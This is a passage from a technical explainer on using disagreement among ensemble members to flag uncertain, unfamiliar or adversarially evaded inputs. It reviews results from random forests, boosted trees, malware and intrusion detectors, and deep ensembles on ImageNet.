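−v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v),

which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split.

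| Vote among five trees | Vote share | Agreement score | Vote entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.97 |

With two labels, the choice between these scores has no practical effect because they all rank inputs in the same order. Any threshold on one matches a threshold on the others, and they have the same AUROC. Smutz and Stavrou chose a linear score only for simplicity.

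With three or more labels, the choice of measure can change which input looks more doubtful. Suppose 100 trees give three labels 50, 50 and 0 votes on one input, and 50, 25 and 25 on another. The vote entropy is 1 bit for the first input and 1.5 bits for the second, so the second looks more doubtful. Measuring the gap between the top two labels reverses the order, because the gap is 0 votes for the first input and 25 for the second.

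Entropy also ignores any order among the labels. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, consider ratings such as poor, fair, good, very good and excellent. If the probability is split evenly between "poor" and "excellent", the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for an even split between "good" and "very good". Their alternative measure takes the entropy of whether the rating is above each of the four steps on the scale, and adds up the four entropies. The first split then scores 4 bits and the second 1 bit.

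### Scores based on probabilities

A vote doesn't record how sure each member is. A model that gives an email a 51% chance of being spam casts the same vote as one that gives it 99%. If half the members predict 51% and the other half 49%, the vote is evenly split even though the predictions are almost identical.

If the members output probabilities, we can separate disagreement from doubt that they share. The usual score is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of member:

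mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions.

The first term measures total uncertainty. The second measures how uncertain the members are individually, which mostly reflects conflicting evidence in the data. Researchers often call the second term data (or aleatoric) uncertainty, and the difference between the two terms knowledge (or epistemic) uncertainty.

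| Predicted chance of spam | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 51%, half 49% | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| Half 95%, half 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Every member 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The ensembles in the first and third rows both have an average prediction of 50%, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them. In the first row, every member predicts that such emails are spam half of the time. That prediction may be correct, as it might be for the charity appeal full of dollar amounts, and more training data of the same kind wouldn't change it. Only the third row shows strong disagreement, with half of the members predicting a probability of spam near 100% and half predicting one near 0%. They can't all be right about the probability, so the training data must not have determined it.

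This separation fails for ensembles of fully grown trees. Each leaf usually contains examples of only one class, so each tree outputs either 0% or 100%. Every member's entropy is then zero, and the mutual information equals the vote entropy. A hard but familiar email will therefore score high on disagreement. One solution is to stop growing the trees earlier, so that leaves contain mixed labels. Another is to average the trees in groups and treat each group as one member.

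For numerical predictions, variance takes the place of entropy. Suppose each member predicts a mean and a variance. The total variance is the variance of the members' means, which measures disagreement, plus the average of their variances. If one member expects 8 minutes and another 12, and both give a variance of 9, the total is 4 + 9 = 13, and only the 4 is disagreement. The disagreement term equals the ambiguity of an ensemble with equal weights. It depends on the units and scale of the predictions, so a single threshold may not suit both short and long emails.

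Mutual information differs from the diversity term that Wood and colleagues derived for cross-entropy, which uses a different average and measures distance from it in the opposite direction. For the ensemble split between 95% and 5%, their formula gives 1.20 bits and mutual information gives 0.71, so a reported amount of disagreement means little without its formula.

### Votes inside a boosted model

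All of these scores assume that the members are alternative models for the same task. This is true of bagged trees, because each is trained to classify every kind of email, using a training set drawn in the same way as the others. Any one of them could replace the ensemble, though it would be less accurate. If the trees disagree on an email, different samples of the same data support different labels for it.

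AdaBoost's members don't fit this description, because each one learns from data weighted towards the examples the ensemble has got wrong so far. In the earlier case of three stumps and ten training examples, every vote was two to one, although every final label was correct. The raw agreement score would be 0.33 for all ten examples, so it would be useless as a warning.

A better score for two labels is the absolute value of the weighted vote divided by the total weight of the members. This is the size of the margin, which Freund and Schapire interpret as confidence in the prediction, and it can be computed for a new input without the true label. The score distinguishes the ten examples, but it still mixes informed disagreement with votes from members that learned mainly from other kinds of email.

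Wood and colleagues compared bagged and boosted stumps on simulated data. As the bagged ensemble grew, the contributions of bias and variance stayed constant and the gains came from diversity. In the boosting methods AdaBoost and LogitBoost, all three quantities changed as members were added, because later members specialised in different parts of the data. An increase in diversity therefore has no simple meaning in a boosted ensemble.

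In gradient boosting, the problem is worse because a late tree only corrects the prediction of the trees before it. The finished model outputs a probability, whose entropy measures total uncertainty. But a probability of 50% from one model could correspond to either the first or the third row of the table above.

### Comparing whole boosted models

In *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) treat each complete boosted model as one member of the ensemble. They train ten models with 1,000 trees each and calculate the mutual information among the ten predictions. The models need some randomness to differ. Stochastic gradient boosting provides it by showing each tree a random half of the training data. Stochastic gradient Langevin boosting instead adds random noise to the values each tree is fitted to and slightly shrinks the existing prediction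 before adding the next tree. After enough rounds, the probability that Langevin boosting produces a given model is roughly proportional to how plausible that model is, given the data and some prior assumptions. Stochastic gradient boosting has no such guarantee, but the two methods performed almost equally well in the experiments.

Ten models take ten times as much computation to train and ten times as much storage space as one. Malinin and colleagues therefore also propose a virtual ensemble, which takes its members from a single boosted model at different stages. Suppose a model's estimate for a long email is 18 minutes after two trees and 17 minutes after three. Both figures estimate the same quantity as the full model. The experiments use ten such stages, 50 trees apart, from the second half of a 1,000-tree model. Prediction takes no longer than usual, since the model only has to save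 partial sums that it calculates anyway. However, any two stages share at least their first 500 trees, so their estimates are strongly correlated and their disagreement tends to be small.

In a simulated problem with two features, each with nine possible values, Malinin and colleagues removed all training examples from a heart-shaped region. Disagreement among ten separate models picked out the empty region perfectly, as did disagreement within the virtual ensemble. A second problem had continuous features and three classes arranged in spirals. There the separate models also disagreed along class boundaries, where data were plentiful, because their splits fell in slightly different places. Disagreement within the virtual ensemble did not distinguish these boundaries well from unfamiliar regions.

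They then ran tests on eight real classification data sets. The unfamiliar inputs were rows from an unrelated data set, usually one about songs, with numerical values rescaled to suit the original columns and categories picked at random. The table gives the AUROC for telling these rows from ordinary test rows. The first column uses the entropy of a single boosted model, and the others use mutual information. All the boosted models use the Langevin method, and the random forest has 1,000 trees in ten groups.

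| Data set | One boosted model | Ten boosted models | Virtual ensemble | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Amazon | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Click | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Internet | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Appetency | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Churn | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Upselling | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Kick | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

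On every data set except Amazon, disagreement was a far better detector than the entropy of one model's predictions, which often did no better than guessing. An ensemble of ten boosted models beat the random forest on seven of the eight data sets. Training several separate forests instead of dividing one into groups made little difference, presumably because the trees in a single forest are already independent.

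The results are different for someone who can train only one boosted model and so has to use a virtual ensemble. On classification tasks, the virtual ensemble did better than the random forest on three data sets, worse on four and equally well on one. It did much worse when the task was to predict numbers. On the "energy" data, for example, its AUROC was 0.32, compared with 1.00 for the forest, so its members tended to disagree less about unfamiliar rows than about ordinary ones. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the members of a virtual ensemble differ enough only when the data has categorical features, as the classification data sets did. Ten separate boosted models did about as well as forests on the numerical tasks, with a higher AUROC on five of nine data sets, a lower one on three and the same one on "energy".

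Disagreement was less useful for finding ordinary mistakes. Malinin and colleagues scored each measure by how well it ranked wrong predictions above right ones, where 100 is perfect and 0 is random. On the Adult data, ten boosted models scored 72 with total entropy and 49 with mutual information. Total entropy scored higher on every data set, and it worked about as well with one model as with ten. Many mistakes happen where the evidence conflicts, and the models can all be uncertain there without disagreeing.

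The unfamiliar rows in these tests came from an unrelated subject, and random categories can produce combinations that never occur in practice. A spam filter that flags song data as unfamiliar may still miss a new kind of spam. The experiments also didn't include inputs designed to keep the models in agreement.

### Where disagreement among boosted trees fails

Haas and Hüllermeier repeated this kind of test on 23 data sets with ordered labels, using ensembles of ten boosted models and the same source of unfamiliar rows. They compared six formulas, three based on entropy and three on variance. The entropy formulas did better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the best overall for ordinary errors was a variance formula that takes the order of the labels into account, so the choice of formula depends on which problem the warning is meant to catch.

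They also found that disagreement isn't always the best detector. On the white wine data, it had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the formula, compared with 0.58 to 0.89 for the members' average uncertainty. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, disagreement had an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.52, compared with 0.81 to 0.87 for average uncertainty. A small training set doesn't explain the failure, because the breast cancer data has 194 rows and disagreement did well on another data set with 186.

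Haas and Hüllermeier attribute such results to how trees treat inputs outside the training data. A tree can't extend a trend, so it sends an odd input to whichever existing leaf its tests lead to. If that leaf contains a mixture of labels, the tree's prediction is uncertain. When this happens in all ten models, their predictions are all uncertain and there is little disagreement between them. An unfamiliar input can therefore look like the first row of the spam table, where every member predicts 50%, although the cause is a lack of evidence rather than evidence split evenly between the labels.

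Ensembles of neural networks behaved differently in the same tests. On the breast cancer data, the networks' average uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.0, meaning their predictions were more certain for practically every unfamiliar row than for the ordinary ones. Their disagreement had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. Neural networks extend trends smoothly and can make very confident predictions far from the data, but separately trained networks often make different ones. For boosted trees, monitoring both disagreement and the members' average uncertainty is safer, even though warnings based on average uncertainty will also flag familiar hard cases.

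### Training examples that keep gaining weight

AdaBoost's example weights are a warning signal that bagging lacks, and they need no second model. If a member has a weighted error of 0.4, the update multiplies the weight of each example the member mislabels by 1.25 and the weight of every other example by 0.83. After ten such rounds, an example that every member got wrong has 9.3 times its original weight, and one that every member got right has 0.16 times.

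Freund and Schapire note that the examples with the highest weights are often outliers, mislabeled or inherently ambiguous, and illustrate this with images of handwritten digits. After four rounds of boosting, one of the highest-weight images was labeled 5, but the ensemble scored it 0.26 as a 0 and only 0.17 as a 5. After 25 rounds, the ensemble chose the right label for most of the high-weight images shown, though sometimes by a small margin. One 9 scored 0.25 as a 9 and 0.22 as a 7.

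A person cleaning a training set could therefore check the examples with the highest weights first. In Dietterich's experiment with 20% of the labels wrong, the mislabelled examples soon had four times the weight of the others on average, so this would probably have found many of them early. A high weight doesn't show whether an example is mislabelled or merely rare, so someone still has to look at the example before correcting or deleting it. AdaBoost also can't assign such a weight to a new email, because the calculation requires the true label.

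## Does disagreement catch malware built to evade detection?

None of the tests on boosted trees used inputs designed to fool a model. Malware is a harder test because its writers gain when a detector classifies it as harmless, and they can keep changing a file until that happens. In 2016, Smutz and Stavrou published the fullest early study of disagreement in this setting. In most of their tests, a split vote exposed nearly all of the disguised files and caused few false alarms on ordinary documents. Later tests with other attacks and detectors suggest that this result is much less general than it first looked.

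### A PDF detector that can answer "uncertain"

Attackers can use program code in a PDF file to take over the computer of whoever opens it. PDFrate, a detector that Smutz and Stavrou built earlier, looks for such files without running them. It extracts 202 features from a file's structure and metadata, such as the number of JavaScript objects and the position of the end-of-file marker. A random forest of 1,000 trees then scores the file by the share of trees that vote "malicious".

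An ordinary forest calls a file malicious if it scores above 50%, but the 2016 study counts scores between 25% and 75% as "uncertain".

As with Krogh and Vedelsby's networks, the members of an ensemble have to extrapolate when an input is far from the training examples, and they do so differently. A disguised file combines features that rarely occur together in either class, so it should split the vote. Smutz and Stavrou tested the first 25 trees of one forest on nine kinds of attack. Almost every tree did better than the forest's average on some kinds and worse on others.

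This argument only covers files that are far from the training data. If malware is disguised well enough to sit close to the harmless training examples, the trees will again agree, but on the wrong answer. Smutz and Stavrou call this a strong evasion and accept that their method can't detect it.

### Disguised PDF files

They tested PDFrate on attacks that other researchers had published. In the first group, by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, the attacker adds decoy features to a malicious PDF so that it resembles harmless ones. The attacker always knows which features PDFrate uses, and in some scenarios also knows its training data, its type of classifier or both. An attacker without the training data collects other PDFs, and one who doesn't know the classifier practises on a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest gap it can find. The table shows how a version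 of PDFrate trained on Contagio, a public collection of 10,000 PDFs, classified the 100 files in each scenario. That version had recognised all 100 files before the attackers disguised them.

| What the attacker knew | Benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Features and classifier | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Features and training data | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Features, training data and classifier | 33 | 67 | 0 |
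| Features (attack optimised against an SVM) | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Features and training data (same attack) | 4 | 95 | 1 |

A simple majority vote would have let through between 72 and 99 of the 100 files in every scenario. With the uncertain verdict, at most 10 passed when the attacker lacked some knowledge, and 33 when the attacker knew everything.

These attackers wanted low scores, but they didn't know they had to get below 25%. A third of the files still did when the attacker could practise on a close copy of PDFrate. An attacker who kept altering each file until its score fell below 25% would probably do better, but the study didn't test this. Smutz and Stavrou advise operators to keep the training data secret and to consider hiding the exact scores, because an attacker can use either to practise.

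The second group of attacks, by Davide Maiorca and colleagues, inserts something malicious into a harmless PDF while changing the file as little as possible. The training data mattered a great deal against these attacks. The Contagio version passed 77 of 100 files that contained a hidden program and 30 of 100 that contained a hidden script. A second version, trained on more than 100,000 documents collected at a university, passed no files of either kind.

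Both versions performed badly when the hidden item was another PDF. The Contagio version passed 93 of these files as harmless, and the university version passed 81. The malicious PDF was inside a compressed part of the outer one, which PDFrate doesn't unpack, so the trees received the features of a harmless document and mostly agreed that it was harmless. When given the inner file by itself, the two versions scored it 97.6% and 100%. Operational systems usually unpack files first, so this gap is easy to close. But all the trees depend on the same feature extractor, so comparing their votes can't reveal evidence that the extractor misses.

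### Android malware from unseen families

A new kind of malware can also evade a detector without being disguised. To test this, Smutz and Stavrou took Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a single SVM, and replaced the SVM with a random forest of 1,000 trees using 891 features. With an ordinary majority vote, the forest detected 92.3% of malware with a false alarm rate of 1.06%, slightly worse than the original's 94% at about 1%.

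They then left one family of related malware out of the training set and tested the forest on it, repeating this for 20 families. On average, the forest labelled 75.2% of an unseen family uncertain and 8.2% malicious, so it flagged 83.4%. The SVM detected 50.6%. Two families mostly passed as benign. One of them can't be detected reliably from Drebin's features, and the other can be only if the training set contains examples of it.

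The comparison unfairly favors the forest. With the uncertain verdict, the forest flagged about 4.9% of harmless apps, almost five times the SVM's false alarm rate. Any detector will catch more malware if it can raise that many alarms. The study didn't test the SVM with its threshold lowered until it also flagged 4.9% of harmless apps, so it can't show how much of the gain came from disagreement.

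### Why feature bagging mattered

The most important result for bagging comes from an experiment with SVMs. Two of the attacks in the PDF table had been optimised against a single SVM, which gave the altered files only an 8.9% probability of being malicious, on average. Smutz and Stavrou asked whether an ensemble of 100 SVMs would do better, and varied how much of the data and how many of the features each member received.

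In the table, a malicious file counts as flagged if the verdict was malicious or uncertain. The last two columns cover attackers who knew only the features and attackers who also knew the training data. All figures are out of 100 files.

| What each SVM received | Undisguised malware flagged | Harmless files passed | Attacks flagged (features known) | Attacks flagged (data also known) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
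| All features, 12.5% of the data | 86 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All features, 50% of the data | 92 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5% of features, all the data | 98 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% of features, all the data | 98 | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 7.5% of features, all the data | 99 | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% of features, all the data | 100 | 2 | 100 | 99 |

Sampling the training data flagged none of the attacks, however small the samples were, but feature bagging with 10% of the features flagged nearly all of them. Smutz and Stavrou suggest that data sampling may have failed because their training set lacked variety. Another possible reason is that SVMs are stable base learners in Breiman's sense, so their boundaries change little from one sample to the next. The ensemble's members would then be nearly identical, and a file that evaded one would evade the rest.

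Feature bagging makes the members depend on different evidence. Suppose that each member sees a random 10% of the features, that all of them classify the original file as malicious, and that altering a feature changes the vote of every member that sees it. An attacker who alters k features then changes about 1 − 0.9ᵏ of the votes. The attacker has to alter 14 features to bring the share of "malicious" votes below 25%, whereas altering one would be enough if every member saw every feature.

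This simple model explains why feature bagging helps, but not why the share of features given to each member mattered so much. With 12.5% of the features per member, the attacker would still have to alter 11 features, yet the ensemble flagged almost no attacks. The altered files may all have had similar scores, so that a small change in the ensemble moved nearly all of them across the 25% line together. When each member had 7.5% of the features, the ensemble caught every attack but also flagged 59 of 100 harmless files.

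Only one of the four feature-bagging settings was therefore usable, and Smutz and Stavrou identified it by testing on the attacks they wanted to catch. A defender can't do that for an attack that hasn't happened yet. Smutz and Stavrou saw no similar need to tune random forests, which draw new features at every split, but they left the question open.

### What the reviews cost

To measure false alarms, Smutz and Stavrou ran PDFrate on 100,000 PDFs that a network monitor had collected from web and email traffic. Antivirus programs run months later identified 273 as malicious. The university version of PDFrate called all 273 malicious, along with 55 harmless files, and labelled another 455 harmless files uncertain. Counting the uncertain files, it flagged 783, of which about 35% were malicious. The Contagio version flagged 1,924 files, and only 14% of those were malicious.

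All 455 of the university version's uncertain files were harmless. On this ordinary traffic, the uncertain verdict caught nothing that a majority vote would have missed, and it added 360 harmless files to the 423 that a majority vote would have flagged. It helps only if some files are disguised or new. If the traffic had included ten more malicious files, disguised by an attacker who knew the features and the classifier, the test results suggest that a majority vote would have caught one or two of them and the uncertain verdict would have raised that to nine. That is one extra attack caught for about every 47 harmless files reviewed.

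The width of the uncertain range controls this trade-off. The table uses the university version, and its last column shows how many of 100 disguised files passed as benign. The attacker again knew the features and the classifier but not the training data.

| Scores labelled uncertain | Files flagged out of 100,000 | Share of flagged files that are malicious | Disguised files that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
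| None (majority vote) | 423 | 65% | 84 |
| 40% to 60% | about 520 | 52% | 31 |
| 30% to 70% | about 690 | 40% | 7 |
| 25% to 75% | 783 | 35% | 7 |
| 10% to 90% | about 1,570 | 17% | 0 |
| 5% to 95% | about 3,290 | 8% | 0 |

For this attack, a range of 30% to 70% would have been better than the standard range, because it let through the same number of disguised files with about 100 fewer reviews. An operator who could handle twice as many reviews could have stopped all 100 disguised files. These figures are for files made without the threshold in mind, and a different attack could have a different best range.

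Reviewing flagged files also produces correct labels, which can improve the forest. The Contagio version flagged 200 of 10,000 other documents from the same network. Smutz and Stavrou added those 200 to its training set with the right labels and ran it on the 100,000 again. It flagged 494 files instead of 1,924, and 55% of the 494 were malicious. Adding all 10,000 documents would have required 50 times as many labels and reduced the number of flagged files only to 460. After the retraining, 14 of the malicious files scored just under 50%, so the uncertain verdict caught real malware in ordinary traffic that a majority vote would have missed.

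### Later attacks on PDFrate

Other researchers soon reported evading PDFrate much more often. QData's *A Tool for Automatically Evading Classifiers for PDF Malware detection* describes a 2016 study by Weilin Xu, Yanjun Qi and David Evans, who started with 500 malicious PDFs and found a version of each that evaded PDFrate.

This doesn't directly contradict the figures from Smutz and Stavrou. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) gives PDFrate's default cutoff as 50%, so a file that scores 45% counts as a successful evasion, whereas the three-way system would label it uncertain. We therefore can't tell from the success rate how many files would have passed without a review. The rate does show how far an attacker who can keep trying may get against a majority vote, and such an attacker could also aim for a lower score.

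Training on attacks is an alternative to watching for disagreement. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) tested Xu and colleagues' attack on a single SVM that used PDFrate's features. At first the attack failed on only 2 of 100 files. After ten rounds of retraining the SVM on files that the attack had produced, it failed on 96. Retraining on a simplified mathematical model of evasion raised the figure to 100, but the SVM then detected noticeably less ordinary malware at low false alarm rates. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) reports that training boosted trees on altered images of digits made them hard to evade without making them less accurate. These studies did not compare retraining with disagreement on the same attack, so they don't prove that retraining is better.

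### When altered inputs get a confident vote

Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) tested the vote as an alarm more directly in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*. They used eight data sets, including the spam emails, and three kinds of ensemble: random forests, XGBoost and a type of forest designed to resist attacks. One of their scores, called ambiguity, is 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the ensemble's probability for one of two labels. If p is a vote share, ambiguity is one minus the agreement score.

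Each test used 500 correctly classified examples, altered in three ways. The first used the smallest change that reverses the prediction. The second and third allowed changes up to two and five times the typical size of those smallest changes. Ambiguity detected the smallest changes well on every data set. This is almost guaranteed, because an attacker who stops as soon as the label changes leaves the ensemble close to evenly divided.

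Ambiguity generally detected altered examples less well as the changes got larger, although forests on two of the data sets were exceptions. The worst case was phoneme, a data set of speech sounds with only five features. Ordinary examples had an average ambiguity of 0.017. The smallest changes raised it to 0.68, but the largest lowered it to 0.008. Examples with the largest changes therefore got more agreement than ordinary ones, so the AUROC was below 0.5 and an alarm based on ambiguity would have been worse than guessing.

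Devos and colleagues had more success with a score based on which leaf an input reaches in each tree, instead of how each tree votes. The score is the number of trees in which the input reaches a different leaf from its closest match among the training examples with the same predicted label. If a new email and its closest match reach the same leaf in 45 of 50 trees, the email's score is 5. Even a small ensemble has far more possible combinations of leaves than there are training examples. On a housing data set with 20,600 examples, eight trees had 385,214 possible combinations. An altered input can therefore reach a combination that is far from that of any training example, even if all the leaves vote the same way.

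This score was the best detector overall, and it did about equally well on small and large changes. But the attacks in the test targeted the predicted label. An attacker who knew about the score could also look for a combination of leaves close to a familiar one. Devos and colleagues accept that their method may inspire new attacks.

### Members that read different features

Neural networks for malware detection can fail even more completely. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, built 24 Android malware detectors by combining four types of neural network with six ways of estimating uncertainty. One of the six was an ensemble of ten networks trained from different random starting points. They altered about 1,100 malicious apps to fool a substitute network similar to DeepDrebin, one of the four types, and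 tested whether the altered apps also fooled the detectors. The table shows the percentage of these apps that each ensemble still recognised as malicious.

| Ensemble of ten | What the networks read | No attack | Mimicry attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Presence of listed features | 96.0 | 64.8 | 0.0 |
| MultimodalNN | Counts of five kinds of feature | 97.5 | 88.1 | 0.0 |
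| DeepDroid | Sequence of instructions | 92.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Droidetec | Sequence of function calls | 99.2 | 96.2 | 80.9 |

Against the strongest attack, the first two ensembles detected none of the altered apps, and their members disagreed too little to give a warning. The average squared error of their probabilities was 1.000, the highest possible value, which means that they gave nearly every altered app an almost zero probability of being malicious. An average of ten probabilities can be that close to zero only if all ten are, so the members agreed on the wrong answer.

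The other two types did far better because they used features that the attacker hadn't targeted. This fits the SVM experiment, where votes became informative only when the members relied on different evidence. Giving one model more kinds of feature evidently isn't enough, since MultimodalNN used five kinds and still failed. The members of an ensemble with one network of each type would probably have disagreed on many of these apps, but Li and colleagues didn't test such an ensemble.

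A mixed ensemble also helps only if someone acts on the disagreement between its members. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) tested a group of different detectors under a consensus rule, which calls a file malicious only if every detector does. The rule caused no false alarms but detected only 54.1% of malware. On files altered to evade one member, a neural network called MalConv, detection fell to 23.8%. An attacker can defeat this rule by fooling only the weakest member. If the other detectors still recognised the altered files, a rule that sends split decisions for review would have flagged them.

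### Intrusion detection in 2026

Recent work has applied mixed ensembles to intrusion detection, where the inputs are measurements of network traffic, such as packet sizes and the time between packets. The two systems below each combine six models of different types, but all six models in a system use the same measurements, so they lack the kind of variety that helped against the Android attacks.

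*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) uses disagreement, measured as the variance of the six models' predicted probabilities, as one of three warning signals. The other two are the entropy of the average prediction and the distance from typical harmless traffic. The system adds up the three signals with weights that depend on the apparent type of attack.

They tested it on seven alterations. Five were standard attacks that follow a model's gradient or an estimate of it (FGSM, two versions of PGD, C&W and SPSA). The other two, which they call injection and morphing, added random noise or a fixed offset to every measurement. Disagreement got the largest weight for four of the five gradient attacks, and the fifth was too weak for its weights to mean much. For morphing, disagreement's weight was only 0.013. The full system's AUROC averaged 0.942 across all seven.

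No signal worked well alone, with AUROCs from 0.138 to 0.549. Reversing the signal that scored 0.138 would have given a fairly good detector, with an AUROC of 0.862. This pattern, which also appeared in the phoneme test, is a reason to check whether high or low values of a signal indicate suspicious inputs before using it to trigger an alarm.

The system's detection rates are much less impressive than its AUROC. Olukola and Rahimi set the threshold to give a 10% false alarm rate, but in their robustness test the system flagged only 2.4% of the FGSM inputs. A detector that finds 2.4% of attacks at a 10% false alarm rate can't have an AUROC above about 0.90, because its ROC curve is still at 2.4% at that point. The reported AUROC for FGSM is 0.943, so the two tests must have used different scores or thresholds.

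Olukola and Rahimi also tried two adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the system to keep its suspicion score low. The better one succeeded 4.2% of the time. But neither attack lowered the suspicion score, and the ordinary six-model ensemble, with no defence, was 95.8% accurate against the better one, compared with 94.4% for the defended system. An attack that hardly affects an undefended ensemble is a poor test of a defence. Olukola and Rahimi warn that the test doesn't guarantee robustness. On a second data set, with 190 measurements instead of 77, the defence made almost no difference to accuracy (52.7% with it and 52.9% without).

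The other system, in *SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026), has six models vote so that any fooled by an attack can be outvoted. It doesn't treat disagreement among them as a warning. Before the vote, it screens out unusual inputs and smooths the measurements. Zaman and Shahzad tested it against two attacks, FGSM aimed at the neural network and ZOO aimed at the random forest. On their 2017 traffic data, the neural network alone was 72.0% accurate under attack and the full system was 84.5% accurate. They report this as a gain of 17.4 percentage points, but it is a gain of 12.5 points, or 17.4% in relative terms.

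An undefended SVM was more accurate than either, at 86.5%. Its precision of 74.8% and F1 score of 80.2% (a measure that combines precision and detection rate) are exactly what a classifier would get by giving every input the same label, if 86.5% of the inputs had that label. Giving every input that label would therefore have been more accurate on this test set than the six-model vote.

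## Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Most unfamiliar inputs aren't attacks. A hospital starts to admit a new kind of patient, a wildlife camera photographs a species missing from its training set, or an English spam filter receives a Finnish email. Nobody designed these inputs to make an ensemble's members agree, so disagreement should reveal them more easily than it reveals disguised malware. Researchers have tested this mostly on neural networks that classify images, and disagreement has worked less well than they first expected.

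### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is several copies of one neural network, trained separately on the same data. Each copy starts from random weights and sees the examples in random order, so the copies end up slightly different. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed using such ensembles to estimate uncertainty. They recommended five members and averaged their predicted probabilities.

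Ensembles can be expected to warn of unfamiliar inputs because their members have to agree near the training examples but not elsewhere, as Krogh and Vedelsby argued for their small networks.

Deep ensembles do not use the bootstrap, which had been the standard way to make members differ. Trees need it because a tree-growing algorithm returns the same tree whenever it gets the same data. A neural network's training can end at many different points, and the random initialization is enough to determine which one it reaches. Resampling therefore adds little benefit, and it leaves each member with only about 63% of the distinct examples, although large networks do better with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) reports no improvement from adding it.

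Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, offered the explanation that different random starts tend to lead to quite different functions, whereas many methods that need less computation only explore variations on a single solution. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained a deep ensemble on each of several reweighted versions of a training set, then split the total disagreement into a part due to the random starts and a part due to the data. The part due to the data was only 11% as large as the part due to the random starts on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes), 30% on ImageNet (1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes), 37% on news articles, and 66% on a set of only 900 images of skin lesions.

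A deep ensemble therefore captures most of the disagreement that a procedure needing much more computation would find, but it captures less when data are scarce. As with bagging, comparing the members can't reveal a chance pattern in the training set that misleads them all.

### The early evidence

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters. The entropy of the average prediction was low for digits and rose for letters as the researchers added members. The members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. Networks trained on photographs of house numbers also became less certain when tested on animals and vehicles, and networks trained only on dogs became less certain when tested on other ImageNet pictures. In each case the ensemble was less overconfident than a single network.

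These results made deep ensembles a standard method, but they are limited evidence that disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs. The main score was the entropy of the average prediction, which measures total uncertainty, so the tests couldn't show whether the results came from disagreement between the models or from uncertainty they shared.

### The ImageNet tests

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separated the two. They trained five copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 200 ImageNet classes. They tested the ensemble on nine collections of images from outside those classes, including other ImageNet classes, plants from iNaturalist, textures, medical images and random noise.

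They compared the ensemble's total entropy with its two components, the members' average entropy and the mutual information, which measures disagreement. They also tried a score called energy, which uses a network's raw outputs before the network converts them into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between outputs. Raw outputs of 10 and 4 for two labels give the same probabilities as 2 and −4, although the first pair suggests much stronger evidence for the label. The energy is about −10 for the first pair and −2 for the second, which counts as more suspicious because its energy is higher.

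The table shows averages over the nine collections, then results for iNaturalist. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when 5% of familiar images are wrongly flagged, which is usually called the false positive rate in such tests.

| Score | AUROC | Missed (%) | Missed, iNaturalist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 0.860 | 62.1 | 59.2 |
| One network, energy | 0.886 | 47.7 | 46.2 |
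| Ensemble, total entropy | 0.882 | 58.0 | 57.2 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 0.881 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 0.835 | 78.8 | 90.1 |
| Ensemble, average energy | 0.902 | 43.4 | 40.1 |

Disagreement among five networks was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than the entropy of one network's predictions. Adding disagreement to the five networks' average entropy, which gives the total entropy, barely changed detection on average and made it worse on iNaturalist.

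In the ImageNet tests, disagreement failed largely because unfamiliar images made the individual networks uncertain. This made average uncertainty a useful warning but limited how strongly the networks could disagree. If half the members give a label a probability of 60% and the other half 40%, their disagreement, measured by mutual information, is only 0.03 bits, compared with 0.71 bits for 95% and 5%. Haas and Hüllermeier saw something similar in boosted trees, which were sometimes all uncertain about unfamiliar rows.

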